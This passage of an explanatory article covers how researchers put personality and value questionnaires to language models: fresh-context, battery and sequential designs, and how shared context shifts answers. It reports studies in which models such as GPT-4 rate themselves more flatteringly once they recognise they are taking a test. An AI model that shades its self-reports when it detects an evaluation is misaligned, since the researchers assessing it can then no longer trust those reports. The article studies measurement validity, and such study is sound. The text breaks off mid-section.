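# Asking language models about their preferences: many questions in one context, or each question in a fresh one

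## What are the ways to put many value questions to a language model?

A value questionnaire is a list of statements about what matters in life or how people ought to act, each with a fixed set of answers. Psychologists wrote such questionnaires for people, and researchers now also give them to large language models. These are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) put 157 items (questions or statements with their answer options) from seven psychological instruments to nine models, to find out whether each model has a recognisable profile of answers.

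A researcher can give a language model the whole questionnaire in one message, ask the items one after another in a conversation, or ask each item in a separate context. A person filling in a questionnaire remembers their earlier answers at least roughly, but with a model the researcher decides how many of those answers are available to it. This choice matters because a model's earlier answers can shape its later ones. According to *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), the internal mechanisms behind this influence differ from model to model.

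### What the model can see when it answers

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces an answer, including instructions, earlier questions and the model's own earlier answers. Researchers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their program send text and receive text back. API calls are stateless by default, so nothing from one call enters the next unless the program sends it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* therefore tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. To ask a fourth question in the same context, the program resends the first three questions and answers and adds the new question at the end. Anthropic also lets developers write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so an experimenter can insert an answer the model didn't give.

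Providers also offer ways to carry history from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text request as independent and stateless, but the same page explains how to store a conversation under an identifier, or link a request to the previous response, so that the history is included automatically. A researcher who wants no history has to leave these features off.

### One questionnaire in three designs

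Take four items, invented here for illustration, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

1. Telling the truth matters more than sparing someone's feelings.
2. A small lie is fine if it saves a friend from hurt.
3. Adults should be free to take risks that endanger only themselves.
4. The state should stop people from making choices they will regret.

Items 1 and 2 conflict, as do items 3 and 4. Here q₁ to q₄ denote the items, a₁ to a₄ the answers, and s the shared prompt, which is the instructions that accompany every call. P(a₃ | s, q₃) is the probability of each possible answer to item 3, given the shared prompt and that item.

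**Fresh-context elicitation** uses four separate calls, each with the shared prompt and a single item. A template from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) consists of a statement that the model is completing a psychometric questionnaire, a demand for a single integer, the questionnaire's instructions, the response scale, one item, and a space for the response. The answer to item 3 depends only on s and q₃.

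**A battery** puts all four items in one prompt, and the model answers them in order in one response. The third answer has the probability P(a₃ | s, q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄, a₁, a₂), which depends on all four items and the first two answers. The model reads every item before it answers the first, so it has read the item about small lies before it rates the item about truth. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and in a battery that reasoning can cover all four items before the model gives any rating.

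In **a sequential questionnaire**, the model gets one item per turn, with the earlier questions and answers still in view. The third answer has probability P(a₃ | s, q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, q₃), because the model has not yet seen item 4. The first item has the same context as it would if asked fresh, provided the shared prompt is the same. At the last item, the model sees the same questions and answers as in the battery, but each earlier answer directly follows its question instead of coming after all the questions. The context may also include the model's reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI offers a setting that makes this reasoning available again for some models, so two sequential studies with identical items can still differ in what the model reads.

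These designs correspond to the single-item, battery and sequential modes of the survey software that Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues describe in *QSTN* (2025).

"Batched questionnaire" covers every design in which several items share a context, and the batch size is the number of items that share it. A batch can be smaller than the full questionnaire. For example, the four items could be split into two batches of two, in three possible ways. Pairing item 1 with item 2 puts the truth item next to its rival, while pairing it with item 3 puts it next to a question about risk. Each answer then depends only on its own batch. With longer questionnaires, a researcher might give each published instrument its own context, so that items share a context only with others from the same scale.

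| Design | Calls | Answer to item 1 depends on | Answer to item 4 depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-context elicitation | 4 | Item 1 | Item 4 |
| Two batteries of two (1 with 2, 3 with 4) | 2 | Items 1 and 2 | Items 3 and 4, answer 3 |
| Battery | 1 | Items 1 to 4 | Items 1 to 4, answers 1 to 3 |
| Sequential questionnaire | 4 | Item 1 | Items 1 to 4, answers 1 to 3 |

The shared prompt comes on top in every cell.

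### What the answers estimate

A researcher can estimate how a model answers a question with no earlier questions or answers in its context by asking it many times, each time in a fresh context, and averaging the results. In a batched questionnaire, the average is instead taken over whatever earlier questions and answers the design happened to place before the question.

Suppose, for example, that the only answers are agree and disagree, and that a model agrees with item 1 in 80% of sequential runs. It then accepts the small lie in item 2 in 20% of the runs where it agreed with item 1, and in 70% of the runs where it disagreed. Overall, it agrees with item 2 in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, or 30%, of runs. If it agrees with item 2 in 50% of fresh contexts, the context effect is 30 − 50 = −20 percentage points. Both the 30% and the 50% can be correct, since they describe the model in different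 situations.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives this calculation a general notation for pairs of yes-or-no questions A and B. The probability of answering α to A and then β to B is p_A(α) times K_AB(β | α), where p_A(α) is the probability of answering α when A comes first, and K_AB(β | α) is the probability of answering β to B after answering α to A. Summing over α gives the average probability of β when B comes second. Kang illustrates how this average can differ from the answer when B comes first with a Gallup poll from September 1997. In that poll, 68% of respondents called Al Gore honest and trustworthy when the question about him came first, and 60% did when it followed the same question about Bill Clinton. The 60% averages over respondents who had just said yes and those who had just said no about Clinton.

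Longer questionnaires have many more possible answer histories. In a sequential run with a fixed order, item 4 follows three answers with five options each, which makes 5³ = 125 histories. If the researcher also shuffles the three preceding items, there are six orders and 750 histories. A model with firm opinions will produce only a few of them, but its average answer is still specific to the orders the researcher used. In a battery, it is also specific to the later items, because the model could see them throughout.

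### Repeated calls are not a crowd

Fresh calls are independent only in the sense that the answer to one cannot influence the answer to another. They are all draws from one model under one shared prompt. If a thousand calls split evenly between agree and disagree, the standard error of the agreement rate is 1.6 percentage points, but only for that model and that prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) lists treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants among the field's errors, because it makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication.

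Repeated draws may hardly vary. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at temperature zero the model picks the most probable token, so repeats come out almost identical. Kang found a related problem in the underlying probabilities of one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Nearly all the probability was on one of the two answers for 17 of 18 question pairs when the prompt asked for a direct evaluation, and for 7 of 8 when it assigned the role of a survey respondent. With probabilities this concentrated, repeated calls almost always return the same answer.

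The wording of a shared prompt can also bias every answer in the same direction, and making more calls does not remove that bias. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of prompt wording on 13 small open models that answered two personality questionnaires in assigned roles. They wrote five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt and compared how much each part changed the answers. In most of the models, rewording the task instruction or changing the symbols that label the options changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item did. The finding may not carry over to a large model's own stated preferences, but it is a good reason to vary the shared prompt even when each item has its own context.

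Separate calls can also include earlier questions and answers. In the experiments of *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's message, lists earlier questions with the answers of a person the model has to imitate. The user's message then contains only the target item, so a log of user messages would show one item per call and omit this history.

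Earlier questions are more likely to carry over into a new conversation in a chat application than through an API. According to OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, since April 2025 ChatGPT's memory has drawn on all of a user's past conversations, unless the user turns that off. Earlier items may therefore influence later answers even when each item is asked in a new chat. Even a temporary chat can use existing memories and custom instructions. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" option that excludes both, which the user has to choose before sending the first message.

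Applications also add their own instructions. Anthropic puts a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps and revises it from time to time. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that these updates do not apply to the API. The same item, put to the same model, therefore has a different s in the app and through the API, although the system prompt does not pass answers from item to item.

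### The model's own answer or a role

The four items can serve two kinds of study. In one, researchers ask for the model's own stated preferences, such as how strongly it agrees that truth matters more than feelings. In the other, they assign the model a role and ask how some person would answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual role prompt as having three parts: a description of a person or group, a stimulus such as a short story, and the questionnaire. Lin also distinguishes characterising a model's behaviour from simulating humans, and asks for different evidence in each case. A simulation has to match data from real people, whereas a claim about the model itself needs evidence that the score measures something in the model.

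The difference affects how to interpret an effect of batching. When a model imitates a person, earlier questions and answers can give it information about that person, so its later answers may move closer to the person's real ones. A shift between designs may still reveal something about the preferences of a model that answers for itself, but there is no record of true answers to check it against. Role studies can show that a mechanism exists, but the size of its effect on a model's own answers needs to be measured separately.

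Models asked for their own view sometimes give no usable answer. Shao and colleagues instructed their models to answer as AI systems and obtained no valid option for 13.3% of items, even after up to five attempts at each. The share was highest, at 35.6%, for one of the extraversion scales, and below 3.4% for items on dominance or moral disengagement. They counted refusals, statements that the item does not apply, and unreadable output together, so it is unclear which of these caused the gaps.

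Some prompts don't specify who is answering. For example, the neutral template in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* opens with "You are completing a psychometric questionnaire", a line that neither names a person nor tells the model to answer as itself. Answers to it are best read as what the model produces when no respondent is specified.

### Item order and option order

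"Order effect" can refer to the effect of item order or of option order. Item order is the sequence of the questions, such as whether the truth item comes before or after the item on small lies. Option order is the sequence of the answers within one item, such as whether the scale starts with "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree". Fresh-context elicitation removes item order because no context holds two items, but option order remains in every design.

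In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), the models received one item at a time, with the options in original or reversed order, while the human participants received the items in random order. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) also used two option orders, for the PVQ-40, a 40-item value questionnaire that describes people and asks "How much like you is this person?". One version lists the answers from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and the other reverses them.

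Item order and answer-option order need separate controls. Reversing the scale cannot remove the influence of item 1 on item 2, and shuffling the items cannot correct a model's habit of picking the last option. Shuffling can also change the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found that when simulated Koreans answered 36 items in a single call, up to 32% of the simulated respondents changed an answer under a random item order, compared with up to 14% between repeats in a fixed order.

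### How a method section can hide the choice

Readers can easily mistake the design of the profiling study by Shao and colleagues. They write that items are "presented sequentially in the original order of each instrument", in the same fixed forward order for every model, and that no information from previous runs reaches the model. A reader could fairly conclude that this was a sequential questionnaire in which the context was cleared between runs but not between items.

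The study used fresh-context elicitation. According to a later passage on experimental settings, the program sent each item as an "independent single-turn API request" and passed no conversation history between items, so the models never saw their earlier answers. "Sequentially" refers to the order in which the program sent its 14,130 planned queries.

The correction changes what the results can support. The study reports that most models gave highly similar answers across five repeated runs. If a model could have seen its earlier answers, part of the pattern within each run could have come from the model staying consistent with them. Sending each item in a separate request rules out that explanation, but the same system message accompanied every item and remains a common influence on the answers. Each user message also contained information about the questionnaire, so the models read somewhat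 more than the statement itself.

Other phrases are just as ambiguous. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, write that their software generates responses by "iterating over the questions", which could equally describe a series of fresh calls or a growing conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is much clearer about a related choice, whether a model still has its questionnaire answers in its context when it later performs a task. "Same-session" means one message thread with no reset between the questionnaire and the task, and "separate-sessions" means independent API calls with the same model and settings but no shared history. The paper also specifies that the 44 items of its Big Five personality questionnaire form a single block, so they share a context with one another even when the task is in a separate session.

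## How much do a model's answers change when questions share a context?

GPT-4 described its own personality more flatteringly when it rated twenty statements in one prompt than when it rated each in a fresh context. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, put the average difference at 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 88th percentile. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared fresh contexts with a sequential questionnaire and found that the size of the change depends heavily on the model.

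In the main experiments of both studies, the models answered without an assigned role, though Sandhan and colleagues also had two GPT models play fictional characters in a separate test. The questions were about personality, so the results apply to value questionnaires only by analogy.

### From one item to twenty

Salecha and colleagues gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. The experimenters varied the batch size from 1 to 20 items, opened a new chat session for every batch and ran 30 trials. Each batch was a battery, because a single prompt contained all its items and asked for one number per item.

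As the number of questions per context rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, a drop of 1.10 human standard deviations. Its scores on the other four traits rose by about 0.75 points, or 1.22 standard deviations. All five scores moved in the direction people tend to find attractive.

The comparison across models used batches of one and ten:

| Model | Average shift in points | In human standard deviations |
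|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Every model shifted in the same direction, and within each developer's range the larger or newer model shifted more. Llama 3 moved over five times as far as Llama 2. GPT-4 had already covered most of its twenty-item shift at ten items. (The paper dates all the experiments to August–December 2023, which can't be right for the Claude 3 versions it lists, since their identifiers carry a date in February 2024.)

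Salecha and colleagues tried the original item order, a shuffle within each trait and a complete shuffle, and the scores became more flattering by a similar amount each time. Shuffling a battery therefore doesn't make it equivalent to using fresh contexts, because each item still shares the prompt with nineteen others from the same questionnaire. The researchers took the result as a sign that question order had no significant effect, but order effects on individual items could cancel out in an average.

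### Recognising the test

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognising, from several items together, that they are taking a personality test. To check this, they showed the models five randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The models that recognised the test more reliably also tended to shift more, but the relationship is loose, since Claude 3 Opus shifted only slightly more than GPT-3.5.

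Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey made its answers more flattering, even when the prompt contained only one item. The effect was about as large as that of putting five items in one prompt without naming the survey.

Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked*, a summary of the study for general readers, describes models as recognizing that they are taking a test after answering a handful of questions. But each batch was a set of test questions, so recognition could affect the first answer as much as the last.

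A fresh context makes it harder for a model to recognize what a question measures, but doesn't prevent it. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* reports that models can often tell which value or trait an established questionnaire item measures from its wording alone. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their targets less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same value or trait agreed less with one another. The subject of an item such as "Telling the truth matters more than sparing someone's feelings" is similarly obvious, even when the item is asked alone.

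### Keeping or dropping the history

Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire twice, once with the items asked one after another in the same context and once with each item in a fresh context. They favour keeping the history because real conversations have one.

Their main interest was whether a model repeats its answers when it takes the questionnaire three times. They first repeated it unchanged. They then varied one feature at a time, with three versions of each: the temperature, the wording of the answer options, the order of the options, the instruction and the phrasing of the items. The temperature was zero except in the runs that varied it. They used four measures of agreement:

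- The total agreement rate is the percentage of items that received the same score in all three runs.
- The distance measure is the average difference in points between two runs on the same item.
- Trajectory consistency compares the pattern of scores across the questionnaire. The calculation smooths each run over four neighbouring items and rescales it to a common average and spread. It then fits a curve with a band of uncertainty to each run, and divides the overlap of the three bands by the range they cover together.
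- OCEAN consistency, named after the initials of the five traits, applies the same calculation to the trait scores, arranged in all 120 possible orders.

Because of the rescaling, the last two measures compare only patterns, not overall levels. If every score in one run were a point higher than in another, both measures would have the same values as for identical runs, but the total agreement rate would be zero.

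History raised the total agreement rate in 26 of the 35 comparisons that varied a feature, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in one. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for two of the five features.

| Model | Option order varied: fresh | Option order varied: with history | Instruction varied: fresh | Instruction varied: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.67 | 59.17 | 25.83 | 20.83 |
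| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.00 | 90.83 | 52.50 | 32.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.67 | 40.83 | 45.83 | 65.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.17 | 43.33 | 25.83 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.33 | 25.83 | 39.17 | 16.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.50 | 35.83 | 13.33 | 76.67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.17 | 66.67 | 43.33 | 43.33 |

With the conversation history in context, all seven models' answers were less sensitive to changes in option order. History had mixed effects when the instruction changed. It made Llama 3.3 70B's answers far more stable but GPT-4 Turbo's less stable, which Sandhan and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 Turbo's heavy training to follow instructions.

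The gain is much weaker for the trait scores that most studies report. OCEAN consistency rose in only 19 of the 35 comparisons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it fell for all five features, even though the total agreement rate rose for four of them. So the paper's conclusion that history improves consistency holds better for individual answers than for the trait scores computed from them.

History also changed the answers themselves. Sandhan and colleagues subtracted each item's score in one condition from its score in the other, so a difference of 4 is a swing from one end of the scale to the other. Of the four models they discuss in detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most widely spread differences, followed by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two GPT models also had the largest changes in their trait profiles. Sandhan and colleagues did not test whether the answers became more flattering,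 so CAPE confirms that a shared context alters self-descriptions but doesn't confirm the direction that Salecha and colleagues found.

In a further test, the experimenters gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only its most recent questions and answers. The more of these they included, the closer its scores came to those with the full history. Its scores therefore depended on the amount of shared context, as GPT-4's did on batch size.

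Question order affected some models but not others. Sandhan and colleagues compared a random order, one that grouped the items by trait and one that cycled through the five traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable across these orders, although conversation history had changed these models the most. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B were sensitive to order, especially when the items were grouped by trait. These two models also chose the neutral option throughout when the experimenters set every earlier answer to it. A small order effect therefore does not imply a small context effect, and the stability that Salecha and colleagues found when they shuffled the questions may not hold for every model in a sequential questionnaire.

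### Newer models and other questions

Most of the models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025 that Sandhan and colleagues tested in an appendix. In the full-size version, history cut the total agreement rate from 64.17% to 14.17%, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a much smaller version, the rate fell only from 22.50% to 20.00%. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that the model overanalysed simple questions, sometimes trying to match its earlier answers and sometimes guessing at a pattern the user might expect. One model isn't enough to show how reasoning models behave in general, but many current models reason before answering, so the older results may not carry over to them.

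The closest repeat of the batch-size experiment gave the models a role to play. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1 to answer as a random member of the public. Each model completed each of four questionnaires (on anxiety, depression, alcohol use and lifestyle) 100 times with one item per call and 100 times with all items in one prompt.

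In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the imagined person scored as significantly healthier when the model saw all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.48 to 5.62 on a scale that runs to 27, a change of 3.4 human standard deviations, while o1's fell only from 13.52 to 11.16. The two exceptions were on alcohol, where GPT-4o barely changed and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire. Because the models answered as someone else, these figures don't measure how much batching changes a model's description of itself.

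Newer models still describe themselves flatteringly on some traits. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion score of 3.10 was close to the human 3.18. These averages can't show how much of the difference depends on the number of questions sharing a context.

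Searches up to October 2026 turned up no other study that gave a model from 2025 or 2026 the same self-description items in both fresh and shared contexts, and none that did so with a value questionnaire or with choices between outcomes. Salecha and colleagues expect their result to extend to other well-known tests, but say it may not hold for traits that are less common in training data or that people judge less. Many value items fall into the second group, since it is much harder to say which answer looks better for "Adults should be free to take risks that endanger only themselves" than for "I worry about things".

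### Is the shift social desirability?

Social desirability bias is a respondent's tendency to give answers that make them look good. The direction of the shift fits that description, but other processes could produce the same scores.

One is yea-saying, a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate it from the trait with a simple model of an answer:

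x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's level of the trait, b the tendency to agree and ε random noise. For a forward item such as "I worry about things", k is +1. For a reverse item such as "I keep my cool", k is −1, and the researcher flips the answer around the midpoint before scoring it. Ignoring m and ε, the score is θ + b for forward items and θ − b for reverse items, so the tendency to agree cancels out when the two are averaged.

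Salecha and colleagues ran GPT-4 on one version of the test with only forward items and another with only reverse items, which they made by adding negations. The average shift was 0.76 points in the forward version and 0.37 in the reverse version. Averaging the two to cancel yea-saying gives a shift of about 0.57 points. This estimate is rough, because a negation can also make a statement harder to process or less recognisable as a test item. Still, yea-saying alone doesn't explain the shift, because it would have made scores on the reverse version less flattering and the shift with only forward items larger than the 0.81 points found with the usual mixture.

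Yea-saying persists even when each item is asked in a fresh context. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire this way and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. A general tendency to agree or disagree accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same answer to every item. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models, which were the most capable, but still present. Single-item scores are therefore biased too, and aren't a neutral baseline for measuring how answers shift with batch size.

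This is compatible with the finding by Shao and colleagues that fresh-context profiles remain stable across repeated runs, because a model that always leans towards agreement will also produce a stable profile.

O'Malley considers two further explanations for the health results. A longer prompt might push a model towards a formal clinical style, or a mix of positive and negative items might pull its answers towards the middle of the scale. The scores count against the second explanation. GPT-4o's depression score was 13.50, the midpoint of the scale, when each item was presented alone, and dropped to 7.34 when all items were presented together. GPT-4's neuroticism score in the study by Salecha and colleagues also moved away from the midpoint.

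A short label naming the test had the same effect as several extra items, which is evidence against prompt length as the cause. A change of style could still explain the shift, because the model can infer from the label both what kind of text it is completing and that someone is assessing it. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because paraphrased items produced a similar shift. The shift also appeared at every temperature from 0 to 1.2, so it doesn't depend on how much randomness there is in sampling.

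The single-item answers may be the less informative ones, which is harder to rule out. A model with little to go on may choose something near the middle, then answer more clearly once it knows what the questions are about. GPT-4's single-item neuroticism score of 2.87 was close to the midpoint of 3, and Meyer and colleagues found that most models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint in fresh contexts. Naming the test can't settle this, because the name also tells the model what the questions are about. Some of O'Malley's results fit this explanation poorly. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score moved from 15.80 to 7.65, crossing the midpoint of 10.5 rather than moving further from it, but the model had been assigned a role.

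There is therefore good evidence that recognising a personality test makes GPT-4 describe itself more flatteringly, but weaker evidence about why. O'Malley proposes using neutral filler items to keep the prompt the same length and changing only whether it reveals that the questions are an assessment.

### Forced choice as a remedy

Reversing the items roughly halved the shift. A more thorough remedy is to offer answers that look equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements and asked, on a seven-point scale, which statement in each pair was more accurate. One pair is "Accept people as they are" and "Enjoy hearing new ideas". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of every statement from 1 to 9, and the two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18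 points. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, the two models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings.

In the scoring model, an answer depends on the difference between how well the two statements fit the respondent. If a wish to look good adds the same amount to both, the difference stays the same. An ordinary rating scale doesn't cancel out this bias, because a respondent can give every attractive statement a high score.

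Okada and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personality profiles, and answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a very good impression. With ordinary ratings, the instruction to make a very good impression shifted answers significantly towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

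The matched pairs recovered the assigned profiles somewhat less well, although most correlations with the true profiles stayed at 0.50 or above. Part of that loss may come from having fewer answers, since 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

This experiment shows that the format resists deliberate faking in an assigned role. Okada and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so it is unknown whether matched pairs would also reduce the shift that appears when a model describes itself without being asked to make a good impression. A direct test would put the same pairs to a model in separate calls and then all in one prompt. For a value questionnaire, researchers would first need new desirability ratings, which Okada and colleagues recommend collecting for each domain and culture because people disagree about which answers are admirable.

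## Why does an earlier question or answer change a later one?

When a model answers a later question, it might stay consistent with its earlier answer, repeat the same number, respond to the topic the earlier question raised, compare the two items, or make less use of each item as the prompt gets longer. These can all produce the same context effect, so researchers have to vary one feature of the context at a time to tell them apart. Recognising the questionnaire as a test can also make all of a model's answers more flattering, but that doesn't explain why one particular question changes the answer to another.

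### Five routes and how to recognise them

The examples in the table come from the four-item questionnaire, with the item on telling the truth followed by the one on small lies.

| Route | Example | Pattern that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's own earlier answer | After agreeing that truth matters more, the model rejects the small lie. | Switching the earlier answer moves the later one in the direction that fits its meaning. The shift shrinks when the experimenter credits the earlier answer to someone else. |
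| Copying an answer pattern or scale use | After answering 5 to the truth item, the model answers 5 again. | The later answer moves towards the same number or letter, even when the items conflict or have nothing in common. |
| Activation of a related topic | Reading about truth makes honesty more prominent when the model rates the small lie. | The later answer shifts equally after either earlier answer, and also when the earlier question has no answer. An unrelated question has less effect. |
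| Comparison between items | A small lie looks harmless after a question about fraud. | Replacing the neighbouring item with a milder or more extreme one changes the shift, even if the earlier answer stays the same. |
| Divided attention in a long prompt | After a hundred items, the model makes less use of the wording of the next one. | Answers become more erratic as the prompt grows, even if the added text is irrelevant filler. |

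Copying is the easiest of these to express as a formula. Kang considers a model that repeats its first answer with probability r and otherwise answers as it would in a fresh context. Let p_A and p_B be its probabilities of saying yes to questions A and B when each comes first. Its probability of saying yes to B after A is then

r × p_A + (1 − r) × p_B = p_B + r(p_A − p_B)

If p_A is 80%, p_B is 50% and r is 0.2, the model answers yes to B in 56% of runs where B follows A. Copying moves the average answer to B towards the average answer to A by a fixed share, r, of the gap between them, whatever the questions are about. Kang cites earlier work on human surveys in which the shifts in answers were almost unrelated to these gaps (correlation 0.04).

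A model may also copy "yes" more readily than "no". The order of the questions then affects how often the two answers disagree. The rate of disagreement when A comes first, minus the rate when B comes first, is (r_no − r_yes)(p_A − p_B). With the same two questions, the answers of a model that copies 30% of its yeses and 10% of its noes would disagree 6 percentage points less often when A comes first.

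In the Clinton–Gore poll, Gore's rating fell from 68% to 60% when the question about him came second, while Clinton's rose from 50% to 57%. Respondents may have compared the two men, but copying about 40% of first answers would produce nearly the same figures, so it is hard to tell comparison from copying using averages alone. A better test would fix the first answer at "no" and change the person it refers to. Gore's rating should then depend on who came before him if respondents are comparing, but not if they are copying.

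Answer labels can also affect the result. Kang put 13 survey pairs to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without an assigned role, and swapped the A and B labels on the options. In four pairs, the swap changed the conclusion about whether the two answers disagreed equally often whichever question came first. The meaning of the options had not changed, so the model was responding partly to the letters. It may have copied a letter or preferred one, but its answers were too close to certain for Kang to tell which.

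There is much less evidence on divided attention. None of the experiments described here varies prompt length on its own, so divided attention remains a possible cause of shifts in preference answers. The neutral filler items that O'Malley proposes would help test this.

### Changing one word of the history

Marcus Armstrong's preprint *Written Once, Read Differently* isolates the effect of a model's own answer. Armstrong chose 120 entities, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each category has six yes/no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" for activities, or "Are most politicians honest?" for social groups. Asking every pair of questions about an entity in both orders gives 30 pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

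Each conversation is a forced history containing a system prompt, a first question, an answer that Armstrong inserted as the model's own, and a second question about the same entity. The first answer is "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other. Nothing else differs, so any difference in the second answer must come from that one token. In the main experiment, the system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, so the results concern an assigned role, although a very loosely specified one.

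Armstrong measures the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. The **coupling** κ of an ordered pair is the change in the log-odds of Yes to the second question when the first answer switches from No to Yes:

κ = log-odds(Yes to question 2, after Yes) − log-odds(Yes to question 2, after No)

Suppose a model calls chess physically demanding with probability 60% after saying that chess is a sport, and 30% after saying that it isn't. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so the coupling, which is their difference, is about 1.25. A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to answer Yes to the second question after a Yes to the first than after a No, and a negative coupling means the reverse.

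Coupling of the same size can change the probability of Yes by very different amounts. A difference between 99.9% after Yes and 99.65% after No also gives a coupling of about 1.25, but a researcher who sampled a few dozen answers would probably never notice it. This matters because for about two-thirds of the test pairs, the model had at least a 99% probability of giving one particular answer to the second question when asked it alone. Averaged over all pairs, switching the first answer still changed the probability of Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B.

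Coupling also leaves out part of the context effect. Suppose the model says yes to the second question 50% of the time in a fresh context, but 30% of the time after the first question, whichever answer the history contains. The coupling is then zero, but the context effect is −20 points. Topic activation could produce this pattern, and so could a comparison that doesn't depend on the answer. A researcher also needs the fresh-context result to detect either one.

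### Earlier answers often push the other way

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), fewer than half the test pairs had positive coupling. If models mainly copied their earlier answers, nearly all pairs would have it. Qwen3-0.6B does fit that pattern, with positive coupling in every pair.

Some negative couplings are consistent, since a respondent who calls chess a sport might reasonably deny that it is mainly a hobby. But consistency can't easily explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had positive coupling in only 12% of pairs. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about favourable qualities, such as honesty and competence, so two-thirds of the pairs among those six join two favourable judgements. If a good opinion on one quality always raised the others, these pairs alone would make roughly a sixth of all couplings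 positive, more than the 12% observed. So in at least some of these pairs, a favourable first answer probably made the second less favourable. That looks more like contrast than agreement, although Armstrong's experiment doesn't test for comparison directly.

### A shared direction inside the models

Armstrong then looked for the effect inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong subtracts the list at a "No" answer from the list at a "Yes" answer to the same question, and calls the result the question's commitment direction. Two questions have similar directions if switching the answer from "No" to "Yes" changes the numbers in a similar way.

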